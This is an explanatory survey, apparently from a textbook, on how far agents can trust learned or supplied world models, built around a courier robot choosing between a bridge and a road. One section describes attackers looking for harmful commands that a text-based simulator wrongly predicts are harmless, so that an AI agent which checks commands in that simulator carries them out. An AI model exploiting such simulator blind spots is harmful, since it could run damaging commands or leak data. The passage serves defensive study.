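The error bound gives a rough estimate of how much poor information limits an agent's performance. If the true p is 0.5 and the agent's information is so poor that its policy can't determine p to within less than 0.1, then (n − 1)(1 − δ) can be at most 50. The agent can therefore guarantee at most half of the best achievable success over all goals up to depth 101, and at most a tenth over all goals up to depth 501.

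For example, suppose a robot believes that p is 0.6 and has to choose between "at most 28 successes in 50 crossings" and "more than 28". It expects about 30 successes, so it chooses "more than 28" and thinks this has about a 67% chance of being right. In fact that choice will be right only 16% of the time, while the other would have been right 84% of the time.

The conclusion concerns guarantees over a whole set of goals, so an agent can still do well at many of them without an accurate model. The robot with the wrong p would still choose correctly between "at most 10" and "more than 10". It can also take the road on every paid delivery and earn 6 each time without knowing anything about the bridge.

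The either-or goals also force the agent to commit on its first move, before it has made any crossings. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can't learn the dynamics in advance must learn some of them as it acts, at whatever speed the environment allows. A robot that can make and survive some trial crossings before it commits may start without a model.

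## When a model is good enough for a decision

A model with errors can still lead to the right choice, so whether it is good enough depends on the decision as well as on the model. Planning with p = 0.95 when the true figure was 0.9 cost the courier robot nothing on a single delivery, but about a fifth of its income over an unlimited series of deliveries in the irreversible version.

### Four sources of error

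A learned model may be wrong because the agent has too little data, as when the courier judged the bridge by ten trial crossings. More crossings would correct this.

More data doesn't help if the model is of a kind that cannot fit the environment. Suppose the bridge holds 90% of the time when dry and 40% when wet, and half of all days are wet. A robot whose model has room for only one value of p will settle on 0.65, so it will cross every day and earn 6.5 on average. It could earn 7.5 by taking the road on wet days. Its model is misspecified, and a thousand more crossings will only make it more certain of 0.65. (Bayesian learning has a similar weakness when the truth is not among its hypotheses.)

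The environment may also change after the agent has collected its data. If the robot has recorded 900 successes in 1,000 crossings and the bridge then weakens to p = 0.5, the success rate over all recorded crossings will take about 3,000 more crossings to fall to 0.6. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes such change as normal for physical systems, and adds that the most important events, such as rare failures, may never appear in the training data.

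Finally, planning tends to pick out a model's mistakes. Suppose the robot can choose among ten bridges, all with p = 0.5, and has tried each of them ten times. There is an 85% chance that at least one bridge will have seven or more successes. If so, the robot will choose the bridge with the best record and expect at least 7 per delivery, but it will earn 5 on average. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the planner selects the one that is most likely to be too high. Researchers call this model exploitation. It gets worse as the planner searches more options, so a better planner can do more harm with the same model.

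### How errors compound

When an agent plans several steps ahead, it feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that 100 steps in a row are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For ten steps, it is about 90%. To reach 90% over 100 steps, each step would need about a 99.9% chance of being right.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the simulation never recovers from one. Real errors can be more or less harmful than that. A wrong prediction may put the simulation in a situation unlike any in the training data, where the next prediction is more likely to be wrong too. But a simulated thermostat that starts a degree too warm soon returns to its usual cycle. Compounding does not always ruin a plan, since MuZero's learned rules for Go still worked in searches far longer than those it had trained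 with.

### Short simulated rollouts

An agent can limit compounding errors by simulating only a few steps at a time. If each step is 99% accurate, a simulated sequence, or rollout, of five steps is entirely right 95% of the time. Janner, Fu and colleagues based their MBPO method on this idea in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). MBPO starts short rollouts from real situations in the agent's stored experience and uses them to train a model-free learner. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this training often uses 5 to 20 simulated steps for every real one.

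MBPO needed less real experience than earlier model-based methods and eventually performed as well as the best model-free ones. But in Janner and colleagues' worst-case analysis, real data was always preferable to simulated data, and they could justify using the model only by adding a measurement of how well it generalised.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, report that MBPO did well on OpenAI Gym, a set of simulated movement tasks, but no better than a random policy on seven of fifteen tasks in the similar DeepMind Control Suite. Their earlier paper, *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024), had traced the failures to the data generated by MBPO's model, because without that data MBPO is just the model-free learner it builds on.

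Short rollouts help limit compounding errors, but they don't protect against other errors in the model. The rollouts in these tests were only one step long, so compounding could not explain the failures. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found two other causes. The model learned to predict the next state and the reward together. When the state values were on a much larger scale than the rewards, training did little to fit the rewards, and the model predicted rewards close to zero. The model also predicted the change in state instead of the next state, which made its predictions on these tasks much more variable. After they corrected both problems, the method beat its model-free counterpart on five of the seven tasks.

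### Disagreement among several models

An agent can also train several models on the same experience, starting each from different random settings or giving each a different sample of the data. The data probably determine the answer where the models agree, but the agent knows too little where they disagree. Comparing the models this way separates lack of knowledge from chance. If five models all put p at 0.5, they agree about the bridge, even though none can predict the next crossing.

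*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several measures of a model's uncertainty with its true errors. The measures were good at detecting wrong predictions, but less good at measuring how far a situation was from the training data. Detecting wrong predictions matters more for choosing actions, since a model can sometimes generalise correctly to unfamiliar situations.

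*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) uses estimated uncertainty to decide how far to continue each rollout. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried this method on one of the failing tasks, making a simulated humanoid stand up, and it did no better than a random policy until they made the same two corrections as before. That is only one task, but caution is warranted more generally because models with the same design and data can share a mistake. If the bridge has weakened since the robot's last crossing, all its models will give the same outdated value of p.

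### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Instead of discarding uncertain predictions, an agent can reduce the reward attached to them. This is most useful when it must learn from a fixed record and can't collect more data. In *MOPO* (2020), Tianhe Yu and colleagues replaced the predicted reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u is the estimated uncertainty of the prediction and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose the courier has seven successes in ten crossings and uses the standard error of its estimate, which is 0.145, as the measure of uncertainty. In units of reward, that is 1.45. With λ = 1, the bridge is worth 7 − 1.45 = 5.55 and the robot takes the road. With 70 successes in 100 crossings, the penalty falls to 0.46 and it takes the bridge. The optimistic bonus for exploration adds a term for uncertainty where this method subtracts one. Optimism makes sense when a trial is affordable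 and the agent can learn from it, and pessimism when it has to make do with what it knows. (Choosing by the worst case over a set of models is a stricter form of pessimism.)

*MOPO* proves that the resulting policy does about as well as any policy that stays where the model's estimated uncertainty, u, is small, provided u is at least as large as the model's true error. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate the true error without knowing the real dynamics. In practice, according to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), developers substitute a measure based on several models, so the guarantee holds only if that measure doesn't underestimate the true error.

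The size of the penalty also matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) tested several values of λ on recorded data from ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. At 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in simulation by exploiting the model's errors. At 2 or more, it became too cautious. A value of 1 worked well, but the team found it by comparing results, and another robot might need another value. For the standing humanoid, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried a method that both filtered out and penalised uncertain predictions, but it too learned nothing useful until they repaired the model.

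### Why a record of failures does not show what went wrong

All these remedies assume that the model is probably at fault. When an agent fails, however, its owner may not know whether to improve the model or the way the agent makes decisions with it. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), which is still under review, proves that the agent's own record may not be enough to determine this, however long it is.

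They define the two shares of the blame by a thought experiment. Keep the agent's decision procedure, but replace its learned model with the true one. If J is the return the agent gets now, J° the return it would get with the true model, and J* the best possible return, then

J* − J = (J* − J°) + (J° − J)

The first bracket is the loss due to the decision procedure, since it remains even with a perfect model. The second is the loss due to the model. It can be negative, because a wrong model sometimes leads a poor planner to a good action by luck.

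For example, suppose the road is closed and the robot courier can use a footpath, the bridge or a ferry. The ferry always gets the parcel there, for a reward of 10, and the footpath never does. The robot's planner considers only the footpath and the bridge. The robot's model predicts that every route will fail, and the planner breaks ties in favour of the footpath, so the robot takes the footpath every day and earns nothing.

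If the bridge has p = 0.9, a correct model would have led the robot to the bridge and earned it 9 on average, so the model accounts for 9 of the missing 10. If p = 0.1, a correct model would have earned only 1, and most of the loss comes from a planner that ignores the ferry. In both cases, the robot's record is the same list of failed trips along the footpath. The model's predictions match that record perfectly because its errors concern routes the robot never took. Always guessing 5 for the model's share of the loss guarantees an average error of at most 5, and no method based on the record can guarantee a smaller one.

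The proof covers only passive observation. Someone who repeatedly sends the robot over the bridge will learn p and can then divide the blame. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 400 pairs of small artificial worlds, where the two worlds in a pair differed only in the effect of one untried action. They identified the cause 50.25% of the time from the agent's record alone, which is about chance, and every time with enough targeted trials of the untried action.

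### Small errors that matter and large ones that do not

A model's overall accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to trust it. Suppose one bridge holds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.495. If the model is right about the first but estimates 0.505 for the second, an error of only 0.01 reverses the choice. Zhu and colleagues show that any error, however small, can do this if the two actions are close enough in value.

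A model can also predict every state wrongly and do no harm. If the courier's model always predicts a brown river when the river is green, no predicted state matches the real one. But the robot's reward doesn't depend on the colour of the river, so every policy has the same value in the model as in reality. MuZero's design also relies on the fact that a model can give the right values without predicting states correctly.

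A tiny error can reverse only a close decision, so the reversal between the two bridges matters little. The robot loses 0.05 per delivery by choosing the worse bridge. Small errors cause large losses when their effects build up over many steps, or when a planner searches through thousands of options and finds those whose value the model overestimates.

### The Dual-Frontier rule

Zhu and colleagues therefore propose to judge a model one decision at a time. The agent has a reference behaviour, which it follows by default, and the model suggests a change. The agent makes the change only if

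S − B − ξ > 0

where S is the estimated advantage of the change according to the model, B is a bound on how far the model's errors could distort that advantage, and ξ allows for the limited number of simulations behind the estimate.

Suppose the courier takes the road by default, and its model estimates p as 0.7. For a single delivery, the bridge has a predicted advantage of 7 − 6 = 1. If the courier can calculate this advantage exactly, ξ is zero. If its estimate of p is certain to be within 0.05 of the truth, B is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and it should cross. If the estimate could be off by 0.15, B is 1.5, and it should stay on the road and gather more evidence about the bridge. If a suggestion's apparent advantage is no larger than ξ, it isn't worth testing yet, because the advantage may come from random variation in the simulations.

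The agent stays on the road because the evidence is too weak to justify the change, though the model may still be right. If the bounds hold and the agent applies the rule at every step, its expected return can't fall below that of the reference behaviour, even if it replans as it goes. It can still have bad luck on a particular run, and the reference behaviour may itself be poor.

### How the bound grows with the horizon

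The paper derives a value for B from the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, ε. Suppose the rewards are known and are never more than R per step. Then the model's value for an action with H steps to go can be wrong by at most

½ H (H − 1) R ε

At each step, the model gives at most ε too much probability to the wrong next states, and an agent in a wrong state can lose at most all the reward still to come. That remaining reward is at most (H − 1)R after the first step, (H − 2)R after the second, and so on down to zero. Adding these up and multiplying by ε gives the formula. An agent comparing two actions has to allow for this error in both estimates, which doubles the advantage one action needs over the other. The table shows the results for R = 1 and ε = 0.01.

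| Steps | Possible error in each action's value | Advantage needed | Largest advantage possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 30 | 4.35 | 8.7 | 30 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 99 | 100 |

Over 100 steps, a model accurate to within one percentage point on every transition would almost never justify a change. The error would have to be about 0.0001 to bring the required advantage down to 1.

Actual errors can come close to the bound. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step after the first and no breakdown ever occurs, but its model includes a 1% chance per step of a breakdown that ends all further reward. The model's estimate of future reward is then too low by 0.44 over 10 steps and by 36.6 over 100. The first error is close to the bound, and the second is about three-quarters of it.

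Long horizons are most dangerous where mistakes are hard to undo. Most mistakes do less harm than a permanent breakdown, and Zhu and colleagues also give a tighter bound that accounts for this. It replaces the reward still to come with the difference between the model's values for the best and worst possible next states. On the recoverable bridge, with rewards scaled so that a success earns 1 and the road 0.6, that difference is always 1, because the robot returns to the depot either way. An error of 0.01 in p then adds up to only about 1 over 100 deliveries, and the robot can safely switch to the bridge if its estimate of p is above roughly 0.61.

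### Getting a bound from evidence

An agent rarely knows ε, so it has to get the bound from data. In a small world, it can test every action in every state, and the resulting bound holds for all later decisions as long as the world doesn't change. In one of the paper's experiments, one such test took 664 real trials and supported 200 decisions, while testing separately for each decision would have taken 350,400 trials.

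Close decisions need a lot of evidence. Suppose the robot knows that one bridge holds half the time and must determine whether another bridge's probability of holding is 0.05 higher or 0.05 lower, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. By the paper's lower limit, it needs at least 67 trials. If the difference is 0.005, the limit rises to about 6,600, because detecting a difference one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many trials.

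In larger environments, the agent can instead use past decisions for which the true advantage is known. If the model's prediction errors on 99 such decisions are sorted by size, the 95th smallest is a bound that the error on a new decision will exceed at most 5% of the time. This method, called conformal calibration, makes no assumption about how the model works, but the new decision has to come from the same population as the old ones.

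The 5% applies to all decisions, including those where the agent keeps its default. If the agent accepts only a tenth of the suggestions, all the failures could be in that tenth, and up to half of its changes could be useless or harmful.

In the paper's tests on small artificial worlds, accepting every change with a positive predicted advantage led to harm in 5.1% of 11,520 cases. The Dual-Frontier rule reduced the harm rate to 0.3%. When the agents had little evidence, the strictest version of the rule sometimes accepted no changes.

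### The tool-use experiments

Zhu and colleagues also tried the rule on language-model agents that call software tools. The agents were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both small by current standards, and the world model was Qwen-AgentWorld. The tasks came from three tool-use benchmarks, BFCL v4, API-Bank and NexusRaven. For each request, the agent wrote a tool call, and Qwen-AgentWorld proposed a revision and predicted its consequences. The rule then decided whether to use the original call or the revision.

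The team calibrated the bound on 20% of the requests and tested on the rest. They compared six rules and gave the same candidate revisions to every rule that could accept them. Three of the baselines each applied a fixed threshold to one signal, accepting a revision if the world model's confidence was high enough, its repeated answers agreed enough, or the predicted risk was low enough. The table shows the average success rate over the three collections.

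| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the revision | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always use it | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Use it if confidence is high | 68.7% | 72.5% |
| Use it if repeated answers agree | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Use it if predicted risk is low | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| Dual-Frontier | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Always following the world model was worse than ignoring it, but following it selectively was much better. Most of the gain didn't depend on the error bound. The Llama agent succeeded 84.6% of the time when it accepted every revision with a positive predicted advantage, and subtracting B and ξ added another 7 points.

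Some of these figures are inconsistent with the paper's statement that all the rules chose between the same two answers, the original call and the revision. On BFCL, the Llama agent succeeded 22.5% of the time when it always used the revision. The confidence rule accepted 99.5% of the same revisions, so its success rate should be within half a point of 22.5%, but the paper reports 35.1%. The Dual-Frontier rule accepted 55.6% of the revisions and kept the original call in the other 44.4% of cases. Even if it accepted every correct revision and every original call it kept was right, its success rate could be at most 22.5 + 44.4 = 66.9%, but the paper reports 78.1%. Either some of the numbers are wrong or the rules did not all choose between the same two answers. Until the team explains this, the 91.6% is weak evidence for the rule.

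### How the experiments relate to the theorem

Even with correct figures, the tool-use results would not test the bound that grows with the horizon, because nobody knows the transition error of Qwen-AgentWorld. The team didn't try to calculate it. They calibrated B on requests whose correct answers they knew. The formula for accepting a revision has the same three terms as in the theory, but its guarantee is statistical and holds on average over similar requests. The paper acknowledges that these tests offer no certificate of the kind available in small worlds.

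In the theorem, the predicted advantage S is a difference in expected return over all remaining steps, but in the experiments it is an average of scores between −1 and 1 that the world model produced for a revision. According to the paper, a score for one predicted outcome does not bound the value of everything that follows. Calibration ties the score to success on these benchmarks, but not to the long-run consequences of a tool call.

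The paper doesn't give the settings for these runs, so the strength of even the statistical guarantee is unclear. It defines ξ as √(2 ln(1/δ) / L), where L is the number of scores in the average and δ is the accepted chance of error. With seven scores and δ = 0.05, ξ would be 0.93, and a revision would need an almost perfect average score to pass. Since the rule accepted more than half of the revisions, the team must have used many more scores or accepted a much higher chance of error. Reducing ξ to 0.1 at δ = 0.05 would take about 600 scores per revision.

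If the figures hold up, the experiments suggest that an estimate of how much a change would help, reduced by an allowance for past errors, can be a better guide to whether to trust a model than the model's confidence alone. To use this rule elsewhere, a developer would need a set of similar decisions with known outcomes and would have to recalibrate whenever the environment changed.

### When someone manipulates the simulator

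An attacker can deliberately look for mistakes in a model that a planner might only run into by accident. For example, an agent might run a command in a simulator first and execute it on the real computer only if the predicted result looks harmless. An attacker who can influence the command then has a reason to find a harmful one that the simulator predicts is harmless.

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) examines this risk by comparing the predictions of two text-based simulators, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, with the results of running 700 short scripts designed to be difficult. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted whether a script would succeed or fail 91% of the time, but predicted its exact output only 48% of the time. The figures for Code World Model were 77% and 23%. In the hardest category, Qwen-AgentWorld got the output wrong 95% of the time.

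Both simulators were biased towards predicting success. They did well on scripts that ran normally and much worse on those that failed or used too much time or memory, which are the cases a safety check most needs to catch. Better training should be able to correct some of these errors, but others are harder to avoid because the result depends on chance or on facts about the real computer that the simulator doesn't have.

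Imgrund and colleagues conclude that a manipulated prediction could lead an agent to run harmful commands, reveal private information or waste money and computing power. They measured the simulators' errors but did not publish complete attacks. They knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a simulator. They recommend treating both the agent and its world model as untrusted. They advise developers to give the simulator accurate information about the real system, compare several predictions, and limit what the agent can do on the real computer whatever the simulator predicts.

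Calibration offers little protection against an attacker, because it assumes that new requests resemble the ones used to set the bound, and an attacker will choose requests that don't. A simulator could pass a calibrated test on ordinary work and still be wrong about most of the commands an attacker sends it.

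## What it means for neither model to be available

To test a model, an agent needs something to compare it with, such as known outcomes, further trials or a default behaviour that people already trust. Without any of these, the agent has no good reason to trust either a supplied model or a learned one. An agent can lack all of them for at least four reasons, and ordinary learning fully deals with only one of those reasons.

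| Situation | Example | Does ordinary learning solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| No model yet, but safe experiments are possible | The bridge is new, and a failed crossing costs one parcel | Yes |
| Experiments may do permanent harm | The bridge is new, and a failed crossing sinks the robot | No, because trying the bridge is itself the danger |
| The truth lies outside every hypothesis the agent can hold | The bridge's strength depends on the river level, which none of the robot's hypotheses mention | No, because more data can make the robot more certain of something false |
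| Models exist, but nothing available can vindicate them | Two engineers' models fit every crossing so far but disagree about frost, and the first frost is due tonight | Sometimes, if a good choice doesn't depend on which model is right |

When the robot would lose only a parcel in a failed crossing, its lack of a model is temporary, because it can learn p by crossing. The other situations are harder, and they can occur together. A robot in an unfamiliar city may face a bridge that could sink it, have no correct hypothesis about it, and have no time to test the ones it has.

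### The Heaven or Hell problem

If some mistakes are permanent, no learner can guarantee good results without further assumptions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the argument for this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Marcus Hutter gave a version of it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It has five premises:

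1. The agent must choose between two actions and has tried neither.
2. In one possible world, the first action brings a high reward at every later step and the second brings a low one. In another possible world, it is the other way round.
3. Nothing the agent does later can undo the choice.
4. Nothing the agent can observe before choosing differs between the two worlds.
5. The agent must do well in whichever world it is in.

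Suppose the road is closed, and the courier robot can use an east bridge or a west bridge. One will always hold, and the other will collapse at the first crossing and sink the robot. With γ = 0.9, the sound bridge is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 and the other is worth 0. The world where the east bridge is sound looks the same beforehand as the world where the west bridge is sound, so the robot must take the east bridge with the same probability q in both. It expects 100q in the first world and 100(1 − q) in the second. The smaller of these is at most 50, which the robot gets by tossing a coin. Without discounting, the robot loses at least 5 per delivery on average in one of the worlds, however many deliveries it has to make.

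A safe alternative reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the road is open and there is only one bridge, which either always holds or collapses at once. If the robot never crosses, it earns 60, which is 40 less than it could have earned on a sound bridge. If it crosses immediately and the bridge is unsound, it loses the 60 it could have earned on the road. The best compromise is to cross immediately with probability 0.4 and otherwise stay on the road for good. The expected loss is then 24 whether or not the bridge is sound, and no policy can bring it below 24 in both cases. Waiting doesn't help, because trips along the road provide no information about the bridge.

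One can object to the fifth premise because the argument is about guarantees, and an owner might be content with a good average over possible worlds. If 90% of such bridges are sound, crossing is worth 90 on average and the road only 60, so the robot should cross. But an agent with no grounds for any such percentage can't calculate the average.

### What each way out concedes

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make success possible into three groups: that errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can get outside help.

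Assuming that every error is recoverable removes the third premise. The regret bound for UCRL2 relies on this assumption, and other work occasionally resets the agent to its starting state. The assumption holds for board games and most laboratory training, but it excludes the cases where failure matters most, since a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Plaut and colleagues also doubt that laboratory training is enough, because a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations in use.

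Some researchers make errors recoverable by changing what counts as success. Hutter proposed comparing each of the agent's choices with what a fully informed agent would do *from the same history*. A fatal choice then counts as only one wrong decision, because no later choice makes any difference. If the courier drops into the river and stays there, its error rate after 1,000 steps is 0.1%. Hutter thought this measure was fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly. It is a fairer way to assign blame, but it doesn't help an owner who needs the parcels delivered.

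An agent with prior knowledge has evidence before it chooses, so the fourth premise fails. Some methods give the agent an exact list of the actions that lead to catastrophe. Others give it one fully safe policy and periodic resets. The agent can then learn everything else by experiment. In both cases an external model is available, at least for the part of the environment where mistakes are permanent. If the list omits a dangerous action, the agent has no protection against it.

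Outside help also gives an agent evidence before it chooses. An agent that can ask a mentor which bridge to take doesn't have to find out by crossing. Plaut and colleagues rely on a mentor, and they acknowledge that without one their own work would also be subject to the Heaven or Hell problem. The mentor must therefore know enough to choose safely. They also measure regret against the mentor's performance, so a robot with an overcautious mentor could have no regret and still earn much less reward than the best policy would.

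### Realizability

A problem is realizable if the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent can consider. Most guarantees for Bayesian agents depend on realizability. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a starting probability, its prior, and after each observation raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that if the true environment is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities even if the environment keeps changing and never returns to an earlier state.

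However, accurate predictions are not enough for good decisions. Hutter notes that convergence covers only the actions the agent takes, while choosing well also requires correct predictions about the alternatives. Heaven or Hell is a realizable problem, since one of the two worlds the agent considers is the real one.

If the truth is not on a Bayesian agent's list of hypotheses, one guarantee about its prediction loss remains. A forecaster loses one bit when it gave probability 1/2 to what then happened, two bits when it gave 1/4, and so on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that the agent's total loss can exceed that of any hypothesis on its list by only a fixed amount, which depends on that hypothesis's prior. For a prior of 1/8, the amount is three bits, however many predictions the agent makes. But the agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates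 of averages may be arbitrarily wrong, and its beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

### A robot that considers only two values of p

Suppose the courier considers only two hypotheses about the recoverable bridge, p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, and thinks them equally likely. The true value is 0.55. The courier's owner orders 100 trial crossings to settle the matter, and 55 succeed, which is a typical result.

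Each success is four times as likely under p = 0.8 as under p = 0.2, so it multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four. Each failure divides them by four. After 55 successes and 45 failures the odds are

4⁵⁵ / 4⁴⁵ = 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 to 1

The robot is now almost certain that p is 0.8. It expects to earn 8 from each crossing and takes the bridge, although the bridge earns only 5.5 on average and the road would earn 6. Over the next 1,000 deliveries, it will earn about 500 less than it would by taking the road.

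More experience usually makes the robot more certain. After 1,000 typical crossings, the odds are 4¹⁰⁰ to 1, a number with 61 digits. The robot would return to the road only if the odds fell below 2 to 1, which would take ten more failures than successes after the trial. There is about a 13% chance of this ever happening, and if it did, a run of bad luck would have led the robot to the right choice.

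The robot's predictions are still guaranteed to be no more than one bit worse in total than those of the better hypothesis, which here is 0.8. But a robot that believed p was 0.2 would have made the better decision and taken the road, even though 0.2 is the worse predictor. The same is true whenever the true p is between 0.5 and 0.6.

If the true p were exactly 0.5, the robot's beliefs would keep shifting for as long as reports of crossings came in. After 10,000 crossings, successes and failures typically differ by around 100 in either direction, so the robot would be almost certain of 0.8 for long stretches and of 0.2 for others.

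A simple check would expose the mistake. If p were 0.8, the chance of 55 or fewer successes in 100 crossings would be about one in 70 million. Bayes' rule doesn't include this check, because it only compares the hypotheses on the list with each other. The check would show that the list was missing a hypothesis, but not which one.

### Why an agent inside its world cannot expect an exact model

The robot could easily fix this mistake by considering every value of p from 0 to 1. The true value would then be among its candidates, and 100 crossings would bring its estimate close to 0.55. This works because the example reduces the bridge to one fixed number. A real bridge ages, and its strength on a given day may depend on the river, the traffic and the people who maintain it.

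Demski and Garrabrant argue that for an agent that is part of its world, no list of hypotheses will be long enough. They contrast such an agent with someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and might be able to hold all of it in his head. An agent inside its world is smaller than the world, so it can't store an accurate, detailed model of the whole world. An exact model would also have to describe the agent, including the model itself.

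Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, give this idea a mathematical form. They treat the agent as a program running inside its environment, just as a pattern of cells can carry out a computation in Conway's Game of Life. The environment always has more capacity than the agent, and from the agent's point of view it is only partly visible and has infinitely many possible states. They conclude that the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution. That conclusion depends on an objective they define, which rewards the agent for continuing to learn new predictions about its own behaviour, so it doesn't follow that a courier that has found a good road should keep experimenting.

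The argument from size also has a limit, which Demski and Garrabrant point out. A small agent could know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, because the description of a large world may be short, as the rules of chess are. It still couldn't work out most of the consequences. Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing what each hypothesis predicts, so a hypothesis is of little use to a learner if nobody can calculate its predictions.

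An agent inside its world can still have useful approximate models, as people do when they plan with ideas such as "bridge" and "flood" rather than atoms. But it loses the proof that its learning will succeed, since the standard proofs assume that its hypotheses include the exact truth.

### Being predicted by others

An exact model is even harder to get when other people or machines predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction, where any map would be false because the builders can see it and are determined to prove it wrong.

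The courier robot can face a similar problem if a thief can read its program and waits on whichever route he expects it to take. If the robot predicts that he will be at the bridge, it takes the road, so he waits on the road and the prediction is wrong. Predicting that he will be on the road fails in the same way. If the two routes are otherwise equally good, the only prediction that can be correct is that he is equally likely to be on either, and it is correct only if the robot also chooses at random.

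The environment may also respond to the agent's general policy as well as its individual actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, mention human drivers who anticipate how a self-driving car will behave. In the courier example, suppose a keeper maintains the bridge only if the robot usually uses it. Then p is 0.9 if the robot usually crosses and 0.3 if it usually takes the road. A robot that starts on the road and tests the bridge occasionally will find that p is about 0.3 and stay on the road, earning 6 per delivery. Its measurements are correct, but it would earn 9 per delivery if it usually crossed.

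### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to what the others will actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to find a varied set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which of those strategies they face.

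Finding a best response to a set of strategies usually takes more computing power than following any one of them, so the best response tends to fall outside the set. In the extreme case, Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. But according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI is harder to compute than any of these environments. It therefore does not consider any environment that contains a second AIXI.

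A set with one strategy per player trivially has a grain of truth if those strategies are best responses to each other, but then the players have nothing to learn. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reviews several impossibility results for larger sets. In one, Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that tiny random changes to the rewards can almost always prevent players from learning to predict each other. In the courier's case, a Bayesian robot has a reason to randomise only if it values the two routes exactly equally, and a random change to the rewards almost always makes the values unequal. If neither the robot nor the thief randomises, they can't both predict correctly and act on their predictions, because one of them would then behave differently.

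Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein published the first general solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Where any definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random, just as the courier and the thief had to. The resulting set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2016 paper, corrected and extended the solution. Foster and Young's result does not apply to their set because its strategies can be listed one by one, so it cannot accommodate arbitrary changes to the rewards. Meulemans and colleagues extended the approach to agents that predict their own actions along with everything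 else.

The solution shows that mutual prediction by equally powerful agents is logically possible, but it doesn't provide a program for computing exact answers. The strategies are only limit-computable, meaning that a computer can approximate them increasingly well but can't determine how close each approximation is. The players must also use the same oracle.

When the players don't know the game, the proof of success has a further weakness, because Wyeth and colleagues compare each player's prospects with the best available *from the history so far*. By that standard, a sunken courier is doing as well as possible, so even a perfect solution to the grain of truth problem would leave the Heaven or Hell problem unsolved.

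### Learning to act well without finding the true model

If several models fit the evidence equally well, the agent may not need to know which is true. In *Optimal Behavior is Easier to Learn than the Truth*, Ortner (2016) describes a setting in which an agent can learn the best behaviour even though it can't identify the true model.

In this setting, a model is a rule for sorting everything the agent has experienced into states. One model of the bridge might sort only by today's weather, and another might sort by whether yesterday was a market day. The models don't include probabilities or rewards, so the agent has to learn them. The agent has a set of these models, and the environment is a Markov decision process under one of them, but the agent doesn't know which one.

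Ortner describes an algorithm called OMS, which Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues published in 2013. OMS picks the model that predicts the highest reward given the evidence so far and acts on that model. If the rewards fall below what a true model would have produced, it rejects the model and picks another. It keeps a false model as long as the rewards are good enough. Even so, its regret grows only with the square root of time, as UCRL2's does when the states are known from the start.

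Ortner uses four models and two actions to prove that an agent cannot always identify the true model. Suppose the courier robot can take either the road or the bridge on the day the bridge opens. Models 1 and 2 differ only in which state the robot is in after crossing the bridge that day, and models 3 and 4 differ only in which state it is in after taking the road that day. If the robot takes the road, it can never tell model 1 from model 2, and if it takes the bridge, it can never tell model 3 from model 4. Opening day comes only once, so no plan of experiments can identify the true model in every case. The robot can still learn to earn as much as possible on average, because the difference concerns a single event in an unlimited series of deliveries.

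The result assumes that the true model is in the set, so a robot with only false models gets no such guarantee. Ortner mentions later work that relaxes this assumption, but the agent then competes only with an approximate model and may never reach the best policy. The result also assumes that rewards are bounded, since otherwise the agent could miss a single enormous reward and never make up for it. Finally, it assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, although the agent may never see the same observation twice.

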